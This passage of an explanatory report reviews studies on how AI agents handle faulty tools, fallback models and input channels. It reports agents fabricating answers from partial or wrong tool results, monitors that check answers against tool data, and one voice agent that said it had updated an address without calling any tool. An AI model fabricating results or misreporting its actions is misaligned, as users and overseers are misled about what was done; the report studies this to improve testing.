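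Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, while the model explains 3.8%. They conclude that the fault type determines how an agent fails more than the model does. The fault type clearly matters, but "determines" is too strong, because most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

They also argue that agents fabricate because they accept faulty data straight away. The better evidence for this is that agents repeated the affected call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data. They also point out that agents that retried a failing call at least three times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a partial result doesn't appear to be a failure, so agents nearly always retry once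 or not at all, and these runs have the most fabrication whatever the agent does. Among runs with an outright denial, the fabrication rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

### Checking the answer against the tool results

Kaynar and colleagues propose a Monitor as a remedy, which combines a second, stronger model with checks written in ordinary code. After an error appears, the Monitor reviews each step and can instruct the agent, for example, to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, code checks whether any of the main figures in it appear in a tool result. The code also recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. A model then checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

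The researchers needed the code because a model alone was poor at detecting fabricated answers. An early version that used only a model rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

With the full Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger model giving advice during the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the Monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

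The Monitor helped least with partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because it starts reviewing steps only after an error, and none occurred. The final check often misses partial results too. The $32,000 total matches the rows the agent received, so recalculating it gives $32,000 again. To catch the mistake, the check would need independent information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

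Simple instructions also did not help agents handle partial or wrong tool results. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it did not fall when tools returned partial results. Kraishan told two models to check every tool result briefly, and they noticed wrong values no more often than before.

### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

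Iannillo and colleagues tested the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of the open model gpt-oss. They ran each in three harnesses on 25 tasks, three times per condition. Across all models and harnesses, faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and harness, so a suite that only counted finished runs would have missed most of the damage.

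The larger model kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The models kept only about 0.4 of their normal score on average, so a difference near either end of that interval would be large. The study found no advantage for the larger model, but it could easily have missed one. This supports a weaker claim than Iannillo and colleagues' conclusion that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance" for these two models.

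Kaynar and colleagues found that the 70B Llama model gave more correct answers after faults than the 8B model, but it may also do better when every tool works. This doesn't contradict Iannillo and colleagues' result, because they measured how much of its normal performance each model kept.

The findings on reasoning are harder to reconcile. Kraishan compared three pairs of models, each pair from the same family, in which one model spends extra time reasoning before it acts. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds of model were about equally likely to reach the same final state as in a normal run. Kaynar and colleagues instead tested the same four agents with and without written reasoning. Without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

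Part of the conflict may come from how Kraishan measured noticing. A reasoning model may recognise a problem in its private reasoning and change course without mentioning it, and the judge would mark that as a failure to notice. The two experiments also make different comparisons, and two models in the same family can differ in more than how long they reason. Kaynar and colleagues' experiment tests more directly whether reasoning reduces false answers, and it suggests that reasoning does.

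### Why long tasks meet more faults

A small chance of failure at each step adds up. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a fault, the chance of getting through ten steps without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of at least one fault is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If each step has a 10% chance of a fault, a 30-step task has about a 96% chance of at least one fault. Even at 1% per step, a 100-step task has a 63% chance.

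If every fault is a plausible wrong value and agents miss 41% of them, as in Kraishan's trials, each step has about a 4.1% chance of an unnoticed wrong value. A ten-step task then has about a 34% chance of at least one.

Real faults aren't independent. An expired password can make every call to one tool fail while the others work normally, so faults will tend to cluster in tasks that use that tool. But Iannillo and colleagues found that agents making more tool calls encountered more faults. The harness that made the most calls averaged 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 for the other two. Scores fell by 82% on a national parks task that needed a long chain of calls, and by 19% on short unit conversions.

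A fault can also make a task longer. In Kraishan's trials, a changed argument name added almost two steps on average, and each extra step can also go wrong. Kraishan and AgentCheck inject only one fault per run, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a second tool fails while the agent is dealing with the first failure.

### When a retry charges the customer twice

In the examples so far, a retry has at worst wasted time, but it can do harm when the tool changes something. Suppose the travel assistant calls `charge_card`, the bank takes £89, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the assistant sees only a timeout. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up, it may wrongly tell the customer that the payment failed.

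AgentCheck requires an agent to acknowledge a timeout and not make up a result. An agent could follow this rule and still pay twice by retrying a payment that timed out.

The usual protection is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The harness gives the payment a unique number and sends the same number with every retry, so the bank can recognise a payment it has already taken. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this and several other protections in harness software built for the study. In the fault trials, Xu caused crashes, lost responses and other faults while replaying 96 model responses recorded in advance, so no live model took part.

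The simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request, while the full version never did. In a later experiment on lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version again never repeated it.

Not all of the 66 trials in which the action went through twice would have caused harm. In 34 of them, the software updated a support ticket twice with the same content, so the second update might have changed nothing. In the other 32, it created a second copy of an alert. In the 34 trials outside this group, the action moved the target from one state to another, and the target rejected the second request because the change had already happened.

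Preventing a duplicate doesn't show whether the first attempt worked, so the full version checks the target system for the result, a step called reconciliation. When Xu turned off only this step, the software made no duplicate changes, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. For the travel assistant, a safe sequence would be to record the payment number, send the payment, check that number with the bank if no answer arrives, and retry only if the bank has no record of it.

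The version with all these protections handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only after saving a record, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. An agency might accept these drawbacks for payments but not for flight searches.

Xu's counts come from one program run repeatedly on the same 24 cases, for 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. Zero duplicates in 200 trials is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from 200 different tasks. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

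### Could the agent have known?

If a tool reports a fare of £120 for a flight that costs £89, the travel assistant may have no way to tell that the fare is wrong. In that case, a test that marks it down for using the fare does not measure carelessness. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can say an agent relied on a false result despite contrary evidence only if the agent received that evidence before it first used the result.

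In one test, an agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation. The system reports success but doesn't make the change. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation. One agent might tell the customer that the flight has changed and look it up afterwards. Another might look it up first, see the old flight, and still tell the customer that it has changed. Both give the same false answer, but only the second had evidence against it when it answered.

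The researchers analysed 141 runs of this test with five models. The counts come from their results for each model.

| When the agent saw evidence against the false result | Runs | Agent relied on the false result |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using it | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| **Total** | **141** | **101 (72%)** |

The overall rate of 72% is a fair measure of how often the false result spread, but it greatly overstates how often agents ignored evidence in front of them (30%). The table doesn't prove that seeing the evidence caused the difference, because more careful agents may be more likely both to look up the reservation and to believe what they find.

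The 84 agents that didn't look first are partly to blame, since He and colleagues had confirmed that a check was possible in every case. Whether an agent should check a successful booking depends on the standard developers want to set. The design of the tool can also affect how often agents check. When the researchers removed a cue to look the reservation up again, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61.

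AgentCheck's population figure came with the year 2011 attached, so the agents had the evidence they needed to catch the problem. Some of Kraishan's wrong values were easy to spot, such as more fuel than the tank could hold. But Kraishan made wrong numbers by changing the real ones by 20% to 60%, and an agent given a wrong share price or fare may have had nothing to compare it with. The 41% of wrong values that agents missed therefore includes an unknown number that they had no realistic way to catch.

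### What counts as recovery

The studies also disagree about what an agent has to do to recover:

| Study | Recovery or success means |
|---|---|
| Kraishan | The files, bookings and other records match those from a separate fault-free run |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The final answer is correct |
| Mazumder and Lia | The agent handles the fault acceptably, for example by reporting it |
| Iannillo and colleagues | The agent keeps a large share of its normal score |
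| Xu | The software reaches the correct final state after a restart, without human help |

Suppose a fare search keeps timing out and the travel assistant tells the customer that it can't find a price. Mazumder and Lia would count this as a pass, and Kaynar and colleagues would count it as an honest failure. Under Kraishan's definition, the agent has not recovered if it books a flight when the same task is run without the fault.

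Kraishan finds that quiet faults barely affect recovery, while Kaynar and colleagues find that they cause the most false answers. Most of this apparent conflict comes from how the two studies score the assistant. If the search returns the wrong fare and the assistant quotes it, Kaynar and colleagues would call the answer fabricated, but Kraishan would count a recovery as long as the booking records were right.

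He and colleagues propose replacing "recovery" with three questions: whether the agent avoided relying on the false result, whether it later changed its mind, and whether it undid any harm. The answers can differ sharply. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence only after relying on the false booking, 26 no longer stood by it at the end, but 14 of the 17 that had seen the evidence before relying on it still did. An agent that changes its mind may still leave harm in place, such as a hotel the customer has already booked for the wrong night.

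*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) defines the recovery rate as the share of detected failures that the system repairs, so undetected failures don't count. If a system meets 100 failures, detects 50 and repairs 45 of those, its recovery rate is 90%, although 55 failures remain. Babu and Agrawal therefore also report a silent-failure rate, the share of completed outputs that are wrong and go undetected.

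Their system chooses a remedy to suit the fault, such as retrying after a timeout or fetching new data when the old data is stale. When each system could make only one recovery attempt, theirs completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for a system that only retried. Most of this evidence comes from simulated tools and faults the researchers had planned for, so it shows more about how well agents choose the right remedy than how well they recognise an unfamiliar fault.

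## Are backup models and other fallback routes tested?

It is fairly easy to test whether a system switches to its backup model, and at least one open-source project does so. Testing whether the backup gives good answers is harder, because an ordinary test run rarely reaches it. Xiong and colleagues found that error-recovery code was among the least tested code in agent harnesses. A separate problem is that some published benchmark scores include a backup model's answers under the main model's name.

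### How 2% of requests can cause half of the failures

Suppose the travel assistant handles 100,000 requests. The main model answers 98,000 of them and fails on 0.1%, or 98 requests. The backup answers the other 2,000 and fails on 5%, or 100 requests. The backup therefore causes just over half of the failures while handling 2% of the requests.

The agency then draws 500 test cases at random from this traffic and sends each one along its original route. About 10 reach the backup. As in the earlier payment example, if the backup fails 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that all 10 cases will pass. A suite that runs only while the main model is working would do worse, because no case would reach the backup.

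If the agency sends 100 cases straight to the backup, the chance of seeing no failures drops to 0.6%. This doesn't test the switch from the main model to the backup, so the agency also needs to make the main model fail in some cases. Ordinary cases are enough to test an outage, because an outage can interrupt any request. A safety classifier, which checks requests and answers for dangerous content, blocks only certain kinds of request, so the agency needs cases that set it off.

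### Four reasons to leave the main model

An outage, a usage limit or a safety classifier can divert a request from the main model. So can a router, which is software that picks a model for each request. A router might send simple questions to a cheap model and requests to plan complicated trips to a stronger one. This is normal operation, so there may be no error in the logs.

| Reason | What can change | What a test should record |
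|---|---|---|
| Outage or error | Model, provider, tool-call format, safeguards | The error and the model that answered |
| Usage limit | The same, and the backup may reach its own limit | Which limits applied and any request that neither model answered |
| Router's choice | Model, reasoning effort, available tools | The router's choice and the version of the router |
| Safety classifier | Model, context, settings, safeguards | The reason for the block, both models' names and where later messages went |

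A backup model may behave differently from the model it replaces. *DSA* (Zhu and Shi, 2026), a paper about an agent that researches stocks, points out that models differ in how much context they can hold, how they call tools and whether they accept images. A backup might therefore handle a short typed request well but fail on a long conversation or a photo of a passport.

### What changes after a safety classifier steps in

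According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request to a model such as Claude Fable 5, the developer's software receives a normal response marked as a refusal rather than an error. A harness that checks only for errors will therefore miss the refusal. Developers can have Anthropic automatically retry the request on another Claude model.

The automatic retry covers only refusals. If the main model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the developer's own code has to handle the error. The travel agency could have two fallback systems, and a test of one wouldn't cover the other. They can also interact. If the backup is overloaded when a classifier blocks a request, the customer gets the refusal, so a fallback that works in a test with little traffic may not work when traffic is heavy.

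The backup doesn't always get the same context as the main model. If a classifier interrupts an answer that is streaming (arriving piece by piece), the backup continues from the text so far but doesn't receive any tool calls in the unfinished answer. If the answer isn't streaming, the backup starts again without any of it. When an agency's app streams answers but its test suite doesn't, the suite tests a different pathway from the one customers use.

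A fallback can also change a request's settings. One reasoning setting works only on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and when a request using it falls back to Claude Sonnet 5, the older model runs with reasoning turned off. This could affect accuracy as well as style. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment on broken tools, which used other models, agents made up answers more often without written reasoning.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the backup model depends on the topic. Claude Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and to Opus 5 on biology or the development of advanced language models, so a user who selects Opus 5.5 may get answers from three models. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no fallback, and each backup has its own safety checks, which may block the request again.

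The classifiers check files, search results and content from connected services as well as what the user types, so an innocent request can still set them off. For example, a customer who uploads a virology conference programme and asks for a flight might set off the biology classifier, though Anthropic gives no rate for cases like this. In Anthropic's own apps, after a classifier is set off, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back.

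The apps switch models by default, but developers who use the API must turn switching on. With default routing, Anthropic picks the backup and can change it later, so a developer may get a different backup from the one they tested. Developers can avoid this by naming up to three backups themselves.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that each request must include the fallback setting. Retry buttons, regenerated answers and requests that return a tool's result often have their own code, which can leave the setting out. In the travel assistant, the customer's first message might include it while the next request, which carries the search results, doesn't. A test that triggers the classifier with the first message would pass, but a customer whose search results triggered it would get a refusal. When several agents share a task, each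 needs the setting, and only the agent whose request is refused switches models.

### How a test can tell that the model changed

A fallback response from Anthropic names the model that answered and usually marks the point where the models changed. A test can't rely on that marker alone, because after a fallback Anthropic sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the backup for about an hour, and those responses have no marker because no model refused them. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to use the response's usage record, which lists each model that ran. Logs that record only the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback answers.

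The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes evaluation software called Inspect that collects this information. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks for each test case. Three details could still mislead a tester:

- Without a fallback, a refusal typically scores zero, just like a wrong answer. Testers can tell Inspect to report refusals as errors.
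- The count for each case includes fallbacks by any model that grades the answer, so a count of one doesn't prove that the agent changed model.
- The fallback option works only through Anthropic's own interface. Inspect ignores it, with a warning, on other companies' cloud platforms and for requests that testers submit in batches.

Logs help only when the change is visible. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Fable 5 had a safeguard for suspected distillation (using one model's answers to train another) that could degrade or alter some answers without notice to the user. Outside testers had no marker to look for. Anthropic apologised and announced on 11 June 2026 that requests flagged by its safeguards for advanced AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

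### Whose score is it?

Some prominent scores for recent Claude models measure a combination of models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which was then the highest. It ran the tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and about 8% of tasks fell back to that model. In a July cost comparison, the company made the combination clear by using the label "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)". In September, it scored Fable 5.1 at 66 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

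These scores legitimately measure a service that a customer can use, but the mix of models behind them depends on the questions. Fable 5 fell back on 9% of tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which tests professional work. A company that mostly asks about biology would get a different mix from either.

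It's hard to tell whether fallbacks became less common with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis reported that backups produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens, whereas the 8% for Fable 5 is a share of tasks. A backup that answers many tasks briefly could handle a large share of tasks but produce a small share of tokens.

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how much the scoring rule can matter. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8's fallback answers included and with refusals counted as failures. The overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

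If Vals AI rescored the same answers, Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct ones on GPQA Diamond ((93.18 − 55.56) ÷ 93.18). Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because it had no chance to answer many of the questions. The higher score is more useful to a customer with fallback turned on, and the lower one to a customer without it.

Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks by model. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. This implies that Opus 4.8 was involved in about 15% of tasks ((22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6)), but the article also gives a refusal rate of about 35%. The two percentages may count different things, and the article doesn't explain the difference. The tasks that changed model may also have been harder, so the gap in pass rates isn't a reliable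 measure of the effect of switching models.

Testers had to do extra work to make this split because Claude Code, the harness they used, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Anyone who saved only the answers and scores would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

### Testing the order of the backups

Zhu and Shi's stock-research agent can use models from several providers as well as models that run on the user's computer. Its developers have 194 tests for the code that connects to these models, chooses between them and reads their settings. Some of these tests check that the system tries the backups in the right order. The 194 tests are part of a selected set of 1,457, all of which passed.

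The tests run offline with mocks. For the travel assistant, a similar test could have a mock main model return an error and then check that the harness calls the first backup. The test is quick and gives the same result each time, but it would pass even if the real backup booked the wrong flights, because the developer wrote the mock's answer.

Zhu and Shi write that the tests check routing and "not semantic equivalence between models", and that they haven't compared the quality of reports from different providers. The perfect pass rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers wrote the tests themselves and settled on the set of 1,457 after trial runs had exposed problems. One test timed out with a newer version of the routing software LiteLLM, even though the project's rules allowed that version, and the developers used an older version for the final run. Even a good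 test of fallback order can therefore go out of date when the routing software changes.

### When Claude requests went to the wrong servers

A request can also take the wrong route and still reach the requested model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the first, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. The requested model still answered, so a test that recorded only the model's name would have missed the fault.

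The error began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message. The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. A test case with a single message would show only one poor answer, even though a user might have received poor answers throughout a conversation.

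Anthropic gives several reasons for taking so long to find the faults. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

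A hypothetical suite of 500 cases shows why noise was such a problem. Suppose 80% of the cases normally pass, but only 60% pass on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. If 16% are misrouted, as in the worst hour, it falls by 3.2 points. Chance alone gives the pass rate a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a team could easily dismiss even the larger drop as noise.

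Another fault depended on conditions that a test may not reproduce. A bug in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's TPU chips sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. It appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and turning on debugging tools could change its behavior. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the bug with a temporary fix in December 2024, and exposed it by removing that fix.

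Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. This should help especially with routing errors, because a suite that runs on separate test servers may never use the faulty route. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, though, even 500 cases sent through the real system would include only about four misrouted ones.

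### Leaving an untested layer without a score

A single pass rate can hide a fault in one part of a system, so *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) scores each part separately. It tests a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders, using 238 test cases in 23 groups. Most groups check one layer of the harness, such as matching a customer's words to menu items. A layer with no test cases is labelled "uncovered" instead of getting a score, so it can't count as a pass. Four of the 23 groups have that label.

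Nearly all the tests run without a language model. The 225 tests in the main run take 2.39 seconds, while a single live conversation with the agent typically takes 73 seconds. The developers can therefore run the tests after each code change, and a drop in any group's pass rate blocks the change.

Zhang and colleagues then broke seven layers, one at a time:

| Broken layer | Fall in overall pass rate | Fall in that layer's pass rate |
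|---|---|---|
| Rejecting off-topic requests | 1.7 points | 36.4 points |
| Detecting what the customer wants | 4.2 points | 25.0 points |
| Deciding when to escalate | 4.6 points | 50.0 points |
| Scanning for attacks | 5.0 points | 63.2 points |
| Rewriting the customer's wording | 5.9 points | 80.0 points |
| Splitting a request into smaller goals | 5.9 points | 90.9 points |
| Matching words to menu items | 26.5 points | 95.2 points |

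The researchers acknowledge that a layer's own tests should fail when someone breaks that layer. The more useful result is that the overall rate moved little in the first six rows. When the agent stopped rejecting off-topic requests, only four of 238 tests failed. The other groups also stayed mostly steady, so the results showed which part needed fixing.

The agent also had a real failure, in which it often ignored customers' confirmations after a series of fixes to the rule that customers must confirm an order. In about half of the rounds in the affected period, an explicit "confirm" led to no order. An overall score from a language-model judge hardly changed, and people found the problem by reading the conversations. The rule belongs to the layer that chooses tools, which is one of the four uncovered groups. The label would have shown the developers that this layer was unchecked, but it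 wouldn't have caught the fault.

The researchers also reintroduced two faults they had already fixed, and neither changed any group's score. They describe this as their rule working as designed, since they claim nothing about behaviour the suite doesn't test. That is too generous for one fault, which made the agent reject reasonable questions about what it could do. The group for rejecting off-topic requests has 11 test cases and would still have shown 100%. One test case is enough to remove the "uncovered" label, so the travel agency would need to report how many cases reached its backup model as well as how many passed.

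## Does a system behave the same when input arrives by another channel?

Systems often behave differently when input arrives by another channel. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models changed their answers when a typed question was presented as an image, and voice apps were less likely than text apps to tell an injured user to get medical help. Companies often use a different model for each channel, so it is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the channel itself. As with a fallback, a customer who phones may get a model that the typed tests were never run on.

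### What happens before the model gets the request

The travel assistant's telephone line turns speech into text and sends the text to the model. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this a cascaded system in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. This design passes on any transcription mistakes and loses the caller's tone and accent. Other systems give the model the sound more directly, through an encoder that turns the recording into numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe models with separate encoders for images, audio and video in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, so the same sentence reaches the model in a different form through each channel.

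Safety training and filters may not work equally well for all of these forms. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have studied safety extensively for text, but much less for combinations of channels. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested 15 models and safety filters on text, images, audio, video and combinations of them. The filters struggled with harmful requests that used several channels, and they were oversensitive to certain patterns in text.

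A system may also use a separate model for speech. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced three audio models for developers, including GPT-Realtime-2 for conversation. Testing an OpenAI text model with typed input therefore provides little evidence of how an app that uses GPT-Realtime-2 for calls will behave.

Common benchmarks leave much of a system's behavior across input channels untested. According to *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), AgentHarm and two other well-known tests of tool use are text-only, while two large speech benchmarks include no tool calls. *XModBench* (2025) reports that benchmarks with several channels are mostly designed to cover many tasks, and less to check whether a model gives the same answer through each channel.

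### Sending the same request twice

A paired test sends each request through two channels and scores both results. For example, the travel agency could type 200 requests to its assistant, then have someone read the same 200 over the phone.

| | Spoken request passes | Spoken request fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typed request passes** | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| **Typed request fails** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
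| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both channels score 80%, so the averages alone would not show that 60 requests, or 30%, succeed through one channel and fail through the other. The agency would want to know if, for example, the 30 requests that fail only by phone all involve spelled-out surnames.

Some disagreement is due to chance. If the assistant had an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each request, typed or spoken, the two results would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The agency therefore needs to type the 200 requests a second time. If the two typed runs disagree on 8% of requests and the typed and spoken runs disagree on 30%, the channel probably matters.

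To find out whether one channel is better overall, the agency can compare the number of requests that pass only when typed with the number that pass only when spoken. Suppose these numbers are 25 and 10. If the channels were equally good, each of these 35 requests would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.7% of the time. This is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on the same Yiddish words. Requests that pass both times or fail both times don't affect the result. The test also can't detect the problem in the table's 30–30 split, because it measures only the difference between the channels' average pass rates.

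Small samples rarely show whether a system behaves the same across channels. If disagreements are equally likely to go either way, five will all go the same way 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI judges with human listeners on sets of at most eight recordings. A method that ignored the pairing flagged seven differences, but the paired test confirmed only two of them.

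### The same question as text and as an image

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. The questions came from three existing benchmarks and a new set of simple algebra problems. The researchers first asked each model to transcribe the image, and their main results include only questions that the model transcribed perfectly.

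| Model | Same answer in all three forms | Failed in at least one form, among questions solved in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% |

Most models did better with text, but the averages could hide a lot of inconsistency. On the algebra problems, Mistral Small scored 60.7% with text, 62.0% with images and 62.0% with mixtures. Yet it gave the same answer in all three forms for only 41.3% of the problems. It must therefore have answered at least 19.4% of the problems (60.7 − 41.3) correctly as text but incorrectly in another form.

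With clear images, reading errors explain very little of the inconsistency. Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency was 90.1% on all questions and 90.3% on those it had read correctly. On a harder version of the test, which added low-resolution images, other fonts and coloured text, the figures were 45.8% and 65.7%. The font made little difference. Most models were more accurate with coloured text than with black, although the colour had nothing to do with the question.

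The control isn't perfect, because a model can transcribe an image correctly when asked to and still misread it while solving the problem. Most of the models were small or inexpensive and from 2025, so current leading models may have lower rates.

There is less evidence about uploaded files. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same kind of inconsistency in complex documents combining text and images.

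### Phoning customer service

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 text-based customer-service tasks into phone calls. A simulated customer calls with a request, such as returning a purchase, changing a flight or fixing a phone plan, and an agent uses tools to change the company's records. To pass, the agent must leave the records in the right state and give the customer the necessary information.

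GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions. Much of the gap between text and voice may come from differences between the models. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice agent with clear speech.

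Comparing the same voice agent under different audio conditions is more informative about the effect of sound. On the retail tasks, adding accents cut xAI's score from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell from 45% to 44%. The accents were synthetic, and Ray and colleagues treat these results as indicative. A suite that used only one clear voice would still have missed a large potential problem for some of xAI's customers.

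Voice agents have since improved. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-voice* that an xAI model raised the best score to 67% in April 2026. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives Artificial Analysis's score for the same model as 52.1%. The 15-point difference may come from the testing conditions, and it is large enough to make comparisons between the two sets of scores unreliable.

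### Did the system mishear, or did it behave differently?

If a voice assistant books a flight to Lisburn instead of Lisbon, it may have misheard the caller or made a mistake after hearing the name correctly. Better speech recognition or asking the caller to confirm the city could fix the mishearing, but would not fix the later mistake.

Ray and colleagues looked for the first serious error in 91 failed calls. In 43 of them, the tasks were ones that text models could do but most voice agents failed even with clear speech. Ten of these failures began with a transcription error by the agent, 13 with a logical error by the agent, and nine with an error by the simulated customer. The other 48 calls involved tasks that most voice agents could do only with clear speech. Transcription and logical errors by the agent accounted for 16 of these failures each. Better speech recognition would therefore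 fix only some of the failures. In one call, the agent said it had updated an address but had not called any tool.

Another approach adds a third route, in which software transcribes the speech before the model answers. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Omni. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the model scored 12.8 points lower with speech than with typed text. Transcribing first recovered 7.5 of those points and left a gap of 5.3. On another benchmark, transcribing first made the results worse. In samples of 200 questions from each benchmark, the transcripts had average word-error rates of 4.65% and 3.28%. According to the paper, the 7.5 and 5.3 points don't cleanly separate hearing from reasoning, because transcription also changes the kind of input the model receives.

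*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested models on recordings paired with contradictory text. Gemini followed the contradictory text in 16.6% of cases, but in only 1.6% when a transcript replaced the recording. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23.2% and 0.9%. This suggests both models gave less weight to spoken words than to the same words in writing. An assistant with this weakness might follow an old booking note instead of what the caller has just said.

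*Talk2Agent* (2026) tests different voice interfaces with the same agent. People recorded spoken instructions for 411 computer tasks, and each interface turns the recordings into text for the agent. According to the paper, the final score still depends on the agent's ability, failures in the test environment and chance, as well as on information lost by the interface.

Changing the model along with the channel can reverse a conclusion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) had two models read the same transcripts and measured how their accuracy varied when a speaker's words and tone conflicted. On one set of recordings, the models were about equally accurate, at 83.2% and 81.8%, but the estimated effect of the conflict was slightly positive for one and negative for the other (odds ratios of 1.12 and 0.78, where 1 means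 no effect). The positive estimate could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 1.37. It is safer to use one model for every channel, as the paper did in its main analysis.

Scores can also depend on whether graders read or hear a reply. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a user asked for an interesting fact and one reply gave three. A person who read the reply liked the extra facts, while one who heard it thought it had strayed from the request. If the agency has people read the typed replies and listen to the spoken ones, a difference in scores may come from the grading channel.

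### Refusals and advice for an injured user

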